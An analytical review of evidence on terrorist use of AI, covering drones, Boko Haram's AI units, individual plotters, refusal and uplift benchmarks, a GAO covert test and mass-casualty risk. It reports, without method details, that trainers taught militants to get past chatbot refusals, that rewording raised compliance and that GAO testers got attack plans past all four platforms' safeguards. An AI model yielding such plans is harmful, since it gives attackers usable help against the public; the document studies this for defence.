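At least 65 violent non-state actors were able to use drones by 2023, according to Cook and colleagues. A 2016 drone attack by IS, probably its first deadly one, killed two Kurdish fighters and wounded two French soldiers. The next year, IS claimed in its propaganda that its drones had killed or wounded 39 soldiers in a week. Mexican cartels took up drones later and on a larger scale.

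Most of these attacks needed little or no AI. With remote piloting, a person steers the drone and chooses the target. Automated navigation, which consumer drones have had for years, can keep a drone steady or help it avoid obstacles. Automated target recognition software identifies a person or object in the camera's view. A drone becomes an autonomous weapon only if it can select a target and attack it without a human decision.

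Non-state groups have carried out the vast majority of their documented drone attacks by remote control, sometimes with help from automated navigation. UNICRI and UNCCT judged in 2021 that terrorist drone use was rare, unsophisticated and heavily dependent on human control. It is no longer rare in some conflicts, but in 2024 Cook and colleagues still described autonomous attacks by terrorists as speculative. State forces have gone further, using AI-powered drones to help with reconnaissance and targeting in Ukraine.

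A reported "swarm" may not involve drones that coordinate with each other. UNICRI and UNCCT use the word for a 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities that involved as many as 25 drones, but a group can launch that many together without coordination software. The United States also blamed that attack on Iran rather than on a non-state group.

Knowledge of drones is also spreading among people with no battlefield experience. *From Propaganda to Practice* (Peterson, 2026) examines instructional material about drones in jihadist media. It describes an American sentenced in May 2026 for an IS-inspired plot he made as a minor. His plan included a drone, but that is not evidence that the drone would have been automated, or even that he could fly it.

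Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects non-state groups to carry out simple attacks with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons within the next few years. Armies hesitate to use such weapons because they may miss, waste expensive equipment or kill the wrong people. Fishman argues that these risks often trouble terrorists less, since many choose undefended targets and cheap weapons. A crude open-weight model could therefore be good enough for terrorists long before it was good enough for an army, and no company could withdraw it.

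The argument is reasonable, but it fits some groups better than others. An organisation that hopes to govern a population has more to lose by killing the wrong people. Many groups may also stick with guns and ordinary bombs because they are dependable. Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, discloses a commercial interest, because his current company sells safety services to AI firms.

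Past delays are a poor guide to when terrorists will adopt autonomous drones. Fishman recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda was neglecting social media. Three years later, the group and its associates were using it in earnest. IS was using drones successfully less than a year after the first signs of its interest in them. A group that wants autonomous drones might therefore adopt them quickly once they are cheap and reliable, but neither example shows when that will be.

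### Which risk factors change

Propaganda and fundraising tools mainly affect the attempt rate. If they bring in more recruits or money, more people may attempt attacks. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that the time between radicalisation and action has shortened over the past 25 years and that AI could shorten it further. That could also raise the success rate, since police would have less time to discover a plot. So far, the evidence shows more propaganda and faster translation, but it doesn't show that these have led to more attacks.

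Drones have a clearer effect on the success rate. They let an attacker strike from a distance, without getting past guards or finding someone willing to die. Better navigation reduces the skill a pilot needs, and reliable target recognition could remove the need for a pilot during the attack.

The severity of attacks has changed least. As Brundage and colleagues pointed out, someone planning a drone attack must obtain the payload as well as the drone, and many governments restrict access to explosives. Narrow AI can replace a translator, a news presenter and perhaps a pilot, but it cannot supply the materials for a larger attack. It could raise the death toll mainly by letting one person direct many armed drones at once, but no terrorist group is known to have done that with autonomous drones.

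## How have terrorists used general-purpose AI models?

Someone planning an attack can ask a general-purpose model about almost any part of the plan, which a translation tool or a drone's autopilot does not allow. Until mid-2026, there was little public evidence that armed groups did this. The most detailed account is now a study of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria. Police and prosecutors have also described a growing number of individual plotters who used chatbots.

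### Boko Haram

Boko Haram has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. Its two rival factions are the IS-aligned Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and a group usually called JAS. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the conflict's death toll at about 43,000. Boko Haram attacks fortified military bases, so its needs are closer to an army's than to those of a few plotters in a city.

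Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published her study of both factions on 10 July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). Juelich had already worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but she said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building.

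Foreign operatives taught the factions to use AI. Former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions in their camps between 2023 and 2025, including one for roughly 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a report by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, quotes a man who remembered the trainers using a projector to show "the top people" how a chatbot worked. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, taught commanders how to phrase questions and get past refusals, and gave advice afterwards. JAS also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

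Juelich thinks armed groups now share knowledge of AI through the same channels they have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics. Kempkey and colleagues had found little evidence that AI spreads this way, but in Boko Haram's case the visitors taught the group how to use it.

Both factions then set up specialist AI units behind the front line. ASIS International reports that the units had five to 20 people. Members questioned the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained other users. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions, with help from IS contacts outside Nigeria. The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, among other models.

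Ordinary fighters generally could not use the models themselves. They passed a question up to a commander or a member of the AI unit, who consulted a model and sent the answer back. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) attributes these rules to the leaders' wish to keep oversight. Control of this kind usually makes a secret organisation easier to detect, and here the dedicated laptops and paid accounts leave evidence that a government could seize or trace. But a unit with its own equipment and trained staff can survive the loss of any one member.

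The factions used AI at every stage of an operation. Beforehand, it helped them identify captured military equipment, deal with faulty weapons, work on explosive devices, and plan attacks and logistics. During an operation, commanders asked it for advice on adjusting their tactics. Afterwards, they used it to review what had gone wrong. Some of the questions were harmless on their own, but others were about weapons and attack planning, which safeguards are supposed to block.

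Former members said the models had refused some of these requests. Operators with enough training could often get round the refusals, and could ask the foreign trainers for help when they could not. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards", but the quote does not show how often the safeguards worked.

The interviewees credited AI with making the group's explosives more powerful, its attacks better coordinated and its losses smaller. One former fighter recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said AI had helped the group learn that 20 fighters were sometimes enough for an attack. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another as telling Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

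His remark is relevant to the problem of tacit knowledge, because people who work with weapons learn partly from mistakes, some of them fatal. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, makes the same point in the university's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), saying that AI allows "trial and error without necessarily having to try". This works only if the model's answers are right. A group that trusts a wrong answer about explosives may have a worse accident than one that proceeds cautiously.

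Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the factions' actual use of AI remained conventional.

### How much the interviews can prove

All of this evidence comes from the memories of people who had left the group. They may have forgotten details, exaggerated their own importance or told a visiting researcher what they thought would interest her. Their accounts of how the factions organised AI use are still fairly credible, because people who attended a training session would know that it took place, and former members of two rival factions described similar arrangements. Klein also told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

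The claims about results are weaker. A former commander may sincerely believe that AI made a bomb more powerful, but he could not observe what the bomb-makers would have done without it. They could also learn from the internet, experienced colleagues and foreign visitors. The fighter's story about the failed attack has the same problem, because losing 60 men might have persuaded a commander to try a smaller force even without AI.

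Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and HSToday reports that she does not claim it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. That limit is hard to reconcile with a statement in her study, quoted by ASIS International, that several improvements together "enabled complex operations" that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone". This could mean that AI's combined benefits made some new attacks possible. But the interviews cannot establish this, since they do not separate AI's contribution from everything else the group was learning.

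The models were also old by the standards of late 2026. Most accounts concern 2023 and 2024, and only one interviewee could describe AI use in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that their systems are built to refuse requests about attacks and weapons, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved greatly since 2024. Boko Haram may therefore get less help from closed models than it used to. But current models contain far more knowledge and are far better at reasoning, so an operator who gets past the safeguards could gain much more than in 2024. Juelich did not test which effect is larger.

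It is also uncertain how many other groups work this way. Juelich thinks IS has probably given its other branches similar training, because it runs them as one network and spreads technical skills among them. Klein sees no reason to think that groups with other ideologies would use AI differently. But Boko Haram has a reputation for being unusually adaptable, so it may be well ahead of the average group. A cell of only a few people could not form a five-person AI unit, but it might not need one if one member knew how to use a chatbot well.

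### Individual plotters

Tech Against Terrorism tracks public incidents in which an attacker or plotter used AI for practical help, including mass violence as well as terrorism and extremist violence. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), published on 1 July, counts more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

These figures show that the practice is real and involves more than one company's product, but not that AI caused the deaths. If a man asks a chatbot for help with his plan and then kills three people in a way he already knew, all three deaths are counted as linked to AI, even though it may have contributed to none of them. The total is also small compared with the thousands of deaths that terrorism causes each year, and the tracker includes mass violence that counts of terrorism might leave out.

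The true number of cases could be much higher. A case becomes public only if investigators learn of the conversations and disclose them. Boko Haram's use of AI, for example, went largely unnoticed for years.

A rise in such cases is also hard to interpret. Small Wars Journal reports that Broekaert and Webber found a significant increase during 2025 in documented plots involving commercial AI tools. Plotters used the tools to learn faster, visualise scenarios and get interactive guidance. But chatbot use was also growing among the general public, which includes plotters. Suppose police uncover 100 plots every year and the share involving chatbots grows from 10% to 50%. AI-assisted plots would rise from 10 to 50, even if AI had not created any extra plots or made any of them more dangerous. Police who have learned to look for chatbot conversations will also find more of them.

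To estimate uplift, researchers would need to check whether plotters who used AI succeeded more often than similar plotters who did not. They could also read the plotters' conversations with the AI and ask whether the same help was available elsewhere. They can start from a count of incidents, which identifies the cases to examine.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* on 28 October 2026. The paper identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, or about one every two months. It examines twelve violent plots in all and compares them with experts' predictions about misuse. It covers only the use of AI in operations, not propaganda. ICCT's count is lower than Tech Against Terrorism's partly because it covers fewer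 regions and does not include mass violence in general.

Three cases illustrate how much both the evidence and the part played by AI can vary.

In the first case, on Christmas Day 2021, British police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with Sarai, a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. He was convicted of treason rather than a terrorism offence. A crossbow is a simple weapon, and Sarai gave him companionship rather than expertise. If the conversations strengthened his resolve, they made him more likely to attempt the attack, but nobody can know what he would have done without them.

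Researchers disagree about how widespread this kind of influence could become. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests that AI may have its greatest social effect through radicalisation. A chatbot can confirm a lonely person's grievances and keep the conversation going for months, as a human recruiter might. But CSIS adds that most socially isolated people do not become terrorists, and that exposure to extremist content rarely leads to violence by itself.

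The second case is a bombing in Delhi that killed several people in November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet the following May. According to CSIS, it accuses the main suspect, who was linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, of using YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive weapon. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that Tech Against Terrorism also connected ChatGPT with the group's research before the explosion.

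A charge sheet is only an accusation. Even if it is true, it does not show that ChatGPT's answers made a difference to the bomb that exploded. The suspect's use of YouTube makes uplift harder to judge, because a video might have taught him the same thing. He may also have needed both, for example if he watched a demonstration and then asked ChatGPT about a step he had not understood.

The third case was still at an early stage in October 2026. In late August, police in Montreal arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack for extremist reasons. They alleged that the teenager had used AI "in the potential planning". ICCT notes that details remained undisclosed, so the case does not yet show what the AI contributed.

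Using a chatbot can also expose a plotter, because the provider may notice the conversation or investigators may later find it on a phone or computer. A plotter who uses a chatbot to avoid involving human accomplices may leave a word-for-word record of the plan. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement when it detects misuse. Running an open-weight model at home avoids detection by a provider, but investigators may still search the computer later.

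### Does AI transform terrorism or make it more efficient?

The fullest sceptical argument appeared two months before Juelich's study. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) ask what terrorists can do with generative AI "that they could not do yesterday". They use the concept of an affordance, a possible use that a person finds in a tool, whether or not its designer intended it. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA found a deadly use for a cheap timer sold to remind drivers about their parking meters.

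Glazzard and colleagues then sort the 19 traits listed by Clarke and Newman and by Cronin into capability, availability and effect. Generative AI does well on availability, since it is cheap, easy to use and open to almost anyone with an internet connection. Its capability is more limited. It can speed up research on a target, but mostly by organising information that was already online. They also warn of "false affordance", where a tool looks useful but isn't. A chatbot's confident but invented answer would be an example.

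They doubt that more propaganda will produce many more terrorists, because people resist persuasion, filter messages through what they already believe and have little attention to spare. They also find no good evidence that prompting a chatbot leads to new methods of attack.

Part of their argument is that terrorists have been quick to adopt newspapers, television and social media, because terrorism depends on communication, but much slower to adopt new weapons. Western leaders warned about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction before the Iraq war in 2003, and about terrorist cyberattacks in 2009. Terrorists have meanwhile killed people with knives and vehicles, and nobody has yet been able to attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation with confidence.

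CSIS reached a conclusion similar to Juelich's. It expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", modestly raising the competence of less able attackers. Familiar weapons usually work well enough, while a new weapon that fails wastes money and can expose the group. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. AI can improve a plan, but it can't make members trust each other or keep an untrained person calm during an attack. David Wells had reached a broadly similar view in a 2025 review.

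Juelich replies that these researchers relied too heavily on what groups post in forums and on messaging apps. "There was very little evidence on what was happening on the ground," she told the Washington Examiner. Groups want their propaganda to be seen but have good reason to hide how they plan attacks, so researchers who study only public material will find a lot of propaganda and very little planning, whatever the groups do in private.

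Glazzard and colleagues disagree with Juelich, but one of their footnotes supports her. It cites a systematic review by Houser and Dong that found 28 suitable studies of AI and terrorism. Only one discussed how terrorists might benefit from easier access to information, and only in passing. Few researchers had studied the kind of use that Juelich later found, so the lack of evidence for it was a weak reason to think it wasn't happening.

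Juelich's study also contradicts a more specific claim, which Glazzard and colleagues cite from an unpublished 2026 paper by the scholar Thomas Hegghammer. He observes that jihadists appear not to be using generative AI and attributes this to a lack of operational need. If Juelich's interviewees are right, two jihadist factions had AI units by 2024 and brought them questions at every stage of their operations. Hegghammer may still be right about most other groups.

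The same is true of the internet connections that AI requires. Glazzard and colleagues point out that only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique were online in 2025, although both countries face severe terrorist threats. This would matter a lot if every fighter needed a connection, but Boko Haram passes questions up to a small unit, so a whole faction can benefit from a few connected laptops.

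Juelich has the better evidence on the speed of adoption, at least for one large organisation. She and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to about whether AI is transforming terrorism. She describes AI as an "operational assistant" that helps militants with everyday problems, and Klein says it makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. Both claims are consistent with the sceptics' view that the gains so far are in efficiency.

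Gains in efficiency can still lead to many deaths. Suppose an insurgent group makes 100 attacks a year that kill an average of five people each. If AI makes each attack 10% deadlier, 50 more people die every year. Now suppose a lone plotter makes one attempt that has a 20% chance of killing five people. The same 10% gain adds only 0.1 expected deaths. As CSIS also recognises, a small improvement matters most for a group that already attacks often, and Boko Haram is such a group.

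Improvements in recruitment, planning and drones may also reinforce one another, so that a group gains more from making them together than separately. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, draw on Cronin's theory that violent extremists favour clusters of cheap new technologies that work well together. A combined effect is plausible, but analysts would need to measure the separate gains to know whether it exists.

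Organised criminals have many of the same needs as terrorists and often more technical skill. GNET describes a market where they can buy "dark" language models without safeguards, and reports that generative AI has reduced the skill needed for some cybercrime. Terrorists have often borrowed methods from organised crime, so they might also buy such tools without developing their own expertise.

British officials took the possibility of terrorists using AI seriously before there was much evidence of its use in attacks. In a 2025 report, Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, set out seven categories of potential harm from generative AI and drew attention to Chail's conversations with Sarai. CREST built on his categories with real examples of terrorist use, which it thinks is beginning to change how extremists operate.

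In the newest review as of October 2026, ICCT takes a position further from the sceptics than earlier reviews did, calling AI a rapidly growing "key feature in terrorist activities". Eleven plots support the view that attackers in the West have begun to use chatbots, but showing that AI is a key feature would require knowing how many plots in the same period did not involve it. ICCT also says the Boko Haram study demonstrates how easily terrorists can bypass all of a chatbot's safeguards. That claim goes beyond Juelich's evidence, because her interviewees had used older models and reported refusals as well as successes.

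Better evidence probably exists, but it is spread across several organisations. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies may see suspicious conversations, intelligence agencies may have secret reports, and researchers may have interviews like Juelich's. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine this information. Companies' records could show, for instance, whether accounts used by Boko Haram received the kind of help that former members remember.

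Both sides also criticise the focus on catastrophic attacks. Glazzard and colleagues argue that hypothetical catastrophes take time and money away from other counter-terrorism work. Juelich thinks public discussion of chemical and biological weapons has distracted people from the routine help that terrorist groups already get from AI. Breaking Defense (2026) similarly criticises AI companies for hiring specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but doing much less about conventional ones. It notes that attacks with explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack.

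## How much do current models help beyond a web search?

Arrests and interviews can show that plotters used a chatbot, but rarely what they could have done without it. Testers can examine this directly by asking a model the questions a plotter might ask and comparing its answers with what that person could have found elsewhere, usually with a search engine.

### How testers measure uplift

The cleanest way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly divide similar people into two groups and give only one group the AI. The result is still an estimate, because the same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI. Researchers have run such trials for some biological and chemical tasks. For most other terrorist activities, testers grade the text of a model's answers instead.

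A model's grade for how much it helps beyond a web search depends heavily on who the testers imagine doing the search. A patient reader with some scientific training will find much more online than a teenager who gives up after the first page of results. The person grading the answers also has to know the subject, because a wrong answer about a weapon can look as convincing as a right one.

AI companies do much of this testing themselves and publish some results in "system cards", which accompany new models. GNET compared several of these cards in August 2026. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a scenario for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards,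 so outsiders cannot tell exactly what they tested. Governments also review some models before release, but Tech Against Terrorism complains that governments concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as a secondary concern.

The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, is the easiest result to publish. It is a poor measure of harm because it treats all answers as equally dangerous. Suppose one model refuses 95 out of 100 requests but gives complete and accurate answers to the other five, which are about mass-casualty weapons. Another refuses only 60, but its 40 answers contain nothing that isn't in an encyclopedia. The first model is much more dangerous despite its better refusal rate.

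### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published what it calls the first AI benchmark built specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Each response answered a single question in English, with no follow-up. The questions covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. A grader who read only the first sentence of each answer would report a refusal rate of 72%.

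Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of all the responses gave usable uplift, meaning real help beyond what a web search would easily provide. If none of the outright refusals did, then roughly three-quarters of the other responses gave an attacker this kind of help.

For each question, the testers used software to run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could find in public sources in a similar amount of time. They then graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, they also considered whether the answer was accurate. On these subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material, and nine gave at least one that was both accurate and practical enough to act on.

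This is a better standard than whether an answer looks alarming, but "at least one" is a low bar that a model could meet with a single lapse among dozens of refusals. The search also had a time limit, so information it missed may still have been online. The result shows that the model was faster or more thorough than a competent searcher, but it doesn't show that the model revealed anything secret.

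Refusal rates varied widely by subject. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about several other kinds of weapon, such as knives and guns. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about keeping an operation secret or using AI agents to plan one. Developers seem to have trained their models to refuse the most recognisable requests and paid less attention to the routine work that takes up most of a terrorist group's time. The gaps are not equally serious. An answer about knives may add almost nothing, because an attacker needs little instruction to use one, but a good answer about explosives could make up for a lack of training.

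Compliance also depended on wording, rising from 17% to 42% when the testers reworded requests without changing the technical content. A different mix of wordings could therefore have made the overall figure of about a third noticeably higher or lower.

The average also depends on the choice of models. Only four of the 27 were closed, although closed models include the most popular chatbots. Two of the others were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model had an equal share of the questions, and these two gave uplift every time they complied, the uplift rate for the other 25 would be about 28%. The two models therefore raise the average somewhat but do not account for most of it.

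Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest apart from the two stripped models. Small differences in the ranking mean little because the 2,500 responses came from 27 models, so each model answered only about 90 questions on average. With that many questions, a model that gives usable help a third of the time could score from about 24% to 43% by chance.

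Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a "deliberately conservative floor" because a real user could ask follow-up questions or try again after a refusal. That is right about the models' willingness to help, but it is less clear that the results understate uplift, because specialists wrote the questions. Knowing what to ask takes expertise, and a beginner who asks a vaguer question may get a vaguer answer. The organisation also offers to help developers with this kind of testing, so it has some interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate.

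### The second round, in October

Tech Against Terrorism shared a larger set of results with CBS in October. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), the organisation tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, including some in which the user openly claimed to be a terrorist, and three in five models failed.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
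|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 27 | More than 130 |
| What the main figure counts | Responses | Models |
| What counts as a bad result | Usable help beyond a web search | One complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or a score below 90 out of 100 |
| Main result | About a third | Three in five |

The July figure of a third is a share of answers, while the October figure of three in five is a share of models, and a model can fail because of one answer. The increase therefore does not show that models became more dangerous between July and October. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a failing answer to each question about mass-casualty subjects, its chance of failing a test with 100 such questions is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. More models will fail a larger test, even if their behaviour stays the same.

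The strict rule still makes sense for the worst weapons. A plotter can ask many times and may need only one good answer, so a model that refuses 99% of the time offers less protection than its refusal rate suggests. But a pass-or-fail result does not distinguish a model that answered once from one that answered every time.

The sample included models without safeguards, all of which failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), so the result also doesn't mean that three in five popular chatbots would help a terrorist. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in its original form. This small model from 2024 is far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Its high score shows that it reliably refuses, but not that it lacks dangerous knowledge.

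Meta replied that its models undergo safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful or illegal uses. Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, said it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules. It also said some of the recommendations could undermine open research. According to the Express Tribune, the researchers found one extremist chatbot but no other evidence of terrorist or extremist groups using the models they tested.

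### The US government's covert test

A benchmark of single questions cannot show what a persistent person could get from a model in a day. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and policy questions for Congress, tried to find out at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026.

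After consulting experts, GAO chose two attack scenarios, one that threatened national security and one that would cause economic harm. It assigned each platform to a scenario at random and replaced the platforms' names with letters to conceal which had produced which result. The safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO's testers got past them in every case.

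Each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible, and concluded that they contained enough information for someone to plan and carry out an attack. The experts also advised GAO on which parts it could check safely. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the people GAO consulted included the commander of a big-city bomb squad.

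None of the information was new, but GAO says the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". This comparison is central to the case for uplift, but it is less well supported than the other findings. GAO's summary of its methods mentions no second team that tried the same task with only a search engine, so the "weeks or months" may be an estimate. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A government investigator may work faster than a beginner, or slower than someone who has studied the subject for years.

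GAO ran the test once on each of the four platforms, and it succeeded every time. That proves this can happen, but it doesn't show how often it would. If a tester had only a 50% chance of success on each platform, all four attempts would still succeed about 6% of the time. The results also don't show which company's safeguards are strongest.

Claude's results in the two studies show that how safe a model appears depends on how it is tested. Claude was one of the safest models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, but GAO obtained a usable plan from it and from each of the other three platforms. A model that refuses most single questions can still help a person who keeps trying for several hours.

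Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems, expand their safeguards and use several layers of security to catch wrongdoing. According to ABC News, all four also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO ran its tests before those changes, so its results can't confirm or refute the claim. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of technology and cybersecurity, acknowledged the companies' assurances but said that misuse of AI "represents a growing risk to our nation".

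The reply about several layers of security has some merit, because a suspended account can at least delay a real plotter. But the suspensions and refusals in GAO's tests did not stop any of the four plans, so the layers were not enough on their own.

### Was it all on the internet anyway?

GAO's finding that the information was not new supports a long-standing objection to warnings about AI and terrorism. The objection is that a motivated person could find public instructions without a chatbot, so a company achieves little by blocking them. This fits the sceptical view in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that AI mainly makes terrorists more efficient.

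Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, responds that this argument assumes the help would come in a single paragraph that turns someone who can't build a weapon into someone who can. A chatbot may instead help in many small ways. It can bring scattered information together, correct a misunderstanding, or treat the plan as a serious project when the plotter is having doubts.

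Small corrections could matter because their effect compounds over many steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and a beginner using a search engine has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If a chatbot raises the chance for each step to 90%, the total rises to 0.9^10, or about 35%, which is roughly three times as high. But if the chatbot makes mistakes that the beginner can't spot and the chance for each step falls to 75%, the total drops to about 6%. A chatbot that provides only public information can therefore still produce uplift, if it is more reliable than the sources the person would otherwise have used.

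The sceptics can reply that planning is only part of an attack. If the same beginner has only a 5% chance of obtaining the materials, building the weapon and avoiding arrest, the chatbot raises the overall chance of success from about 0.5% to 1.7%. That is still a threefold increase, but most attempts would fail with or without the chatbot. Both sides can accept this calculation and still disagree about whether to emphasise the tripling or the low final number.

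The value of the time saved is also uncertain. A plotter who finishes a plan in a day has fewer chances to reconsider, and the authorities have less time to notice. But they have often discovered plots when the plotters talked to other people or tried to buy something, so faster research would not necessarily remove the stages that are riskiest for the plotter.

The evidence supports some parts of Hadley's reply much better than others. GAO showed that chatbots can combine public information into a plan that experts consider feasible. Tech Against Terrorism's comparison suggests that some answers are better than what a competent searcher would find in the same time. Neither study measured encouragement or whether a chatbot corrects more of a beginner's mistakes than it introduces. The July benchmark could not have measured encouragement because it stopped after one answer.

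The objection is therefore strongest for people with relevant training and for simple attacks that need little planning. It is weaker for a beginner with an ambitious plan, who may find all the necessary pages and still not know which of them are right. CSIS expects terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available products. If so, even modest help from ordinary chatbots could reach many of the people who want it.

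### Would anyone carry out the attack?

No test of this kind measures whether a real person would carry out an attack. GAO's investigators stopped once they had a plan. A real plotter would also have to spend money, take risks, keep the plan secret for weeks and be willing to kill. Many people who ask a chatbot about violence may be curious, briefly angry or writing a novel, and nobody knows what proportion of them would act.

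Researchers cannot settle this question with a controlled trial of would-be attackers, because giving half of them a chatbot would be indefensible. Laboratory volunteers are a poor substitute because they do not intend to hurt anyone.

Known cases cannot show how often a chatbot's harmful answer leads to harm. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. The gunmen became known because they attacked, and the users in Yemen because the company noticed them. Someone who read a chatbot's answer, lost interest and told nobody would not appear in either group.

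Tests that grade answers also don't measure what a company does after it notices a dangerous conversation. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a case in which a shooter allegedly planned an attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the local police, but the company did not. A warning to the police might have mattered more than the quality of any one answer.

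Digital Public Square and the Christchurch Call Foundation are developing a benchmark that uses AI to simulate conversations, including ones in which the user glorifies terrorist attacks. It should show whether a chatbot challenges such a user or plays along, which a test that asks a single question can't show. Because the users are simulated, the benchmark will measure how the chatbot behaves but not what a real person would do after the conversation.

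## Would human-level AI put mass-casualty weapons within reach of small groups?

A chatbot that helps someone plan a shooting or bombing makes a familiar kind of attack easier. But no terrorist group has yet killed thousands of people with a biological or nuclear weapon, partly because these groups have lacked the expertise, which human-level AI would by definition have.

### Why ability and motive rarely meet

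Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Killing a very large number of people takes both the ability and the wish to do it, and few people have the ability. A virologist spends years training among teachers and colleagues, and usually ends up with a career and a settled life to lose. The people most drawn to mass murder seldom have the patience or stability to get through that training. People with the ability may therefore be less likely than average to have the wish.

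AI could weaken this separation by giving people expertise without years of supervised training. Amodei imagines a model guiding an ordinary person through the whole process over weeks or months, much as a support line helps a customer fix a computer. More of the people who want to kill on that scale would then be able to, even if their number did not change.

AI could greatly increase the number of people with both the motive and the skill to kill on a mass scale, even though both traits are rare. As an invented example, suppose one person in a million would kill a huge number of strangers if they could, and one in 100,000 has the skill. Among eight billion people, 8,000 would have the motive and 80,000 the skill. If the traits were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.08, so there would probably be nobody. If AI gave the skill to one person in 1,000, the expected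 number would rise to eight, a hundredfold increase. If skilled people had previously been ten times less likely than others to have the motive, the starting figure would be 0.008 and the increase would be a thousandfold. "Skill" here leaves out materials, money and luck.

The separation has failed before. Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before he could stand trial.

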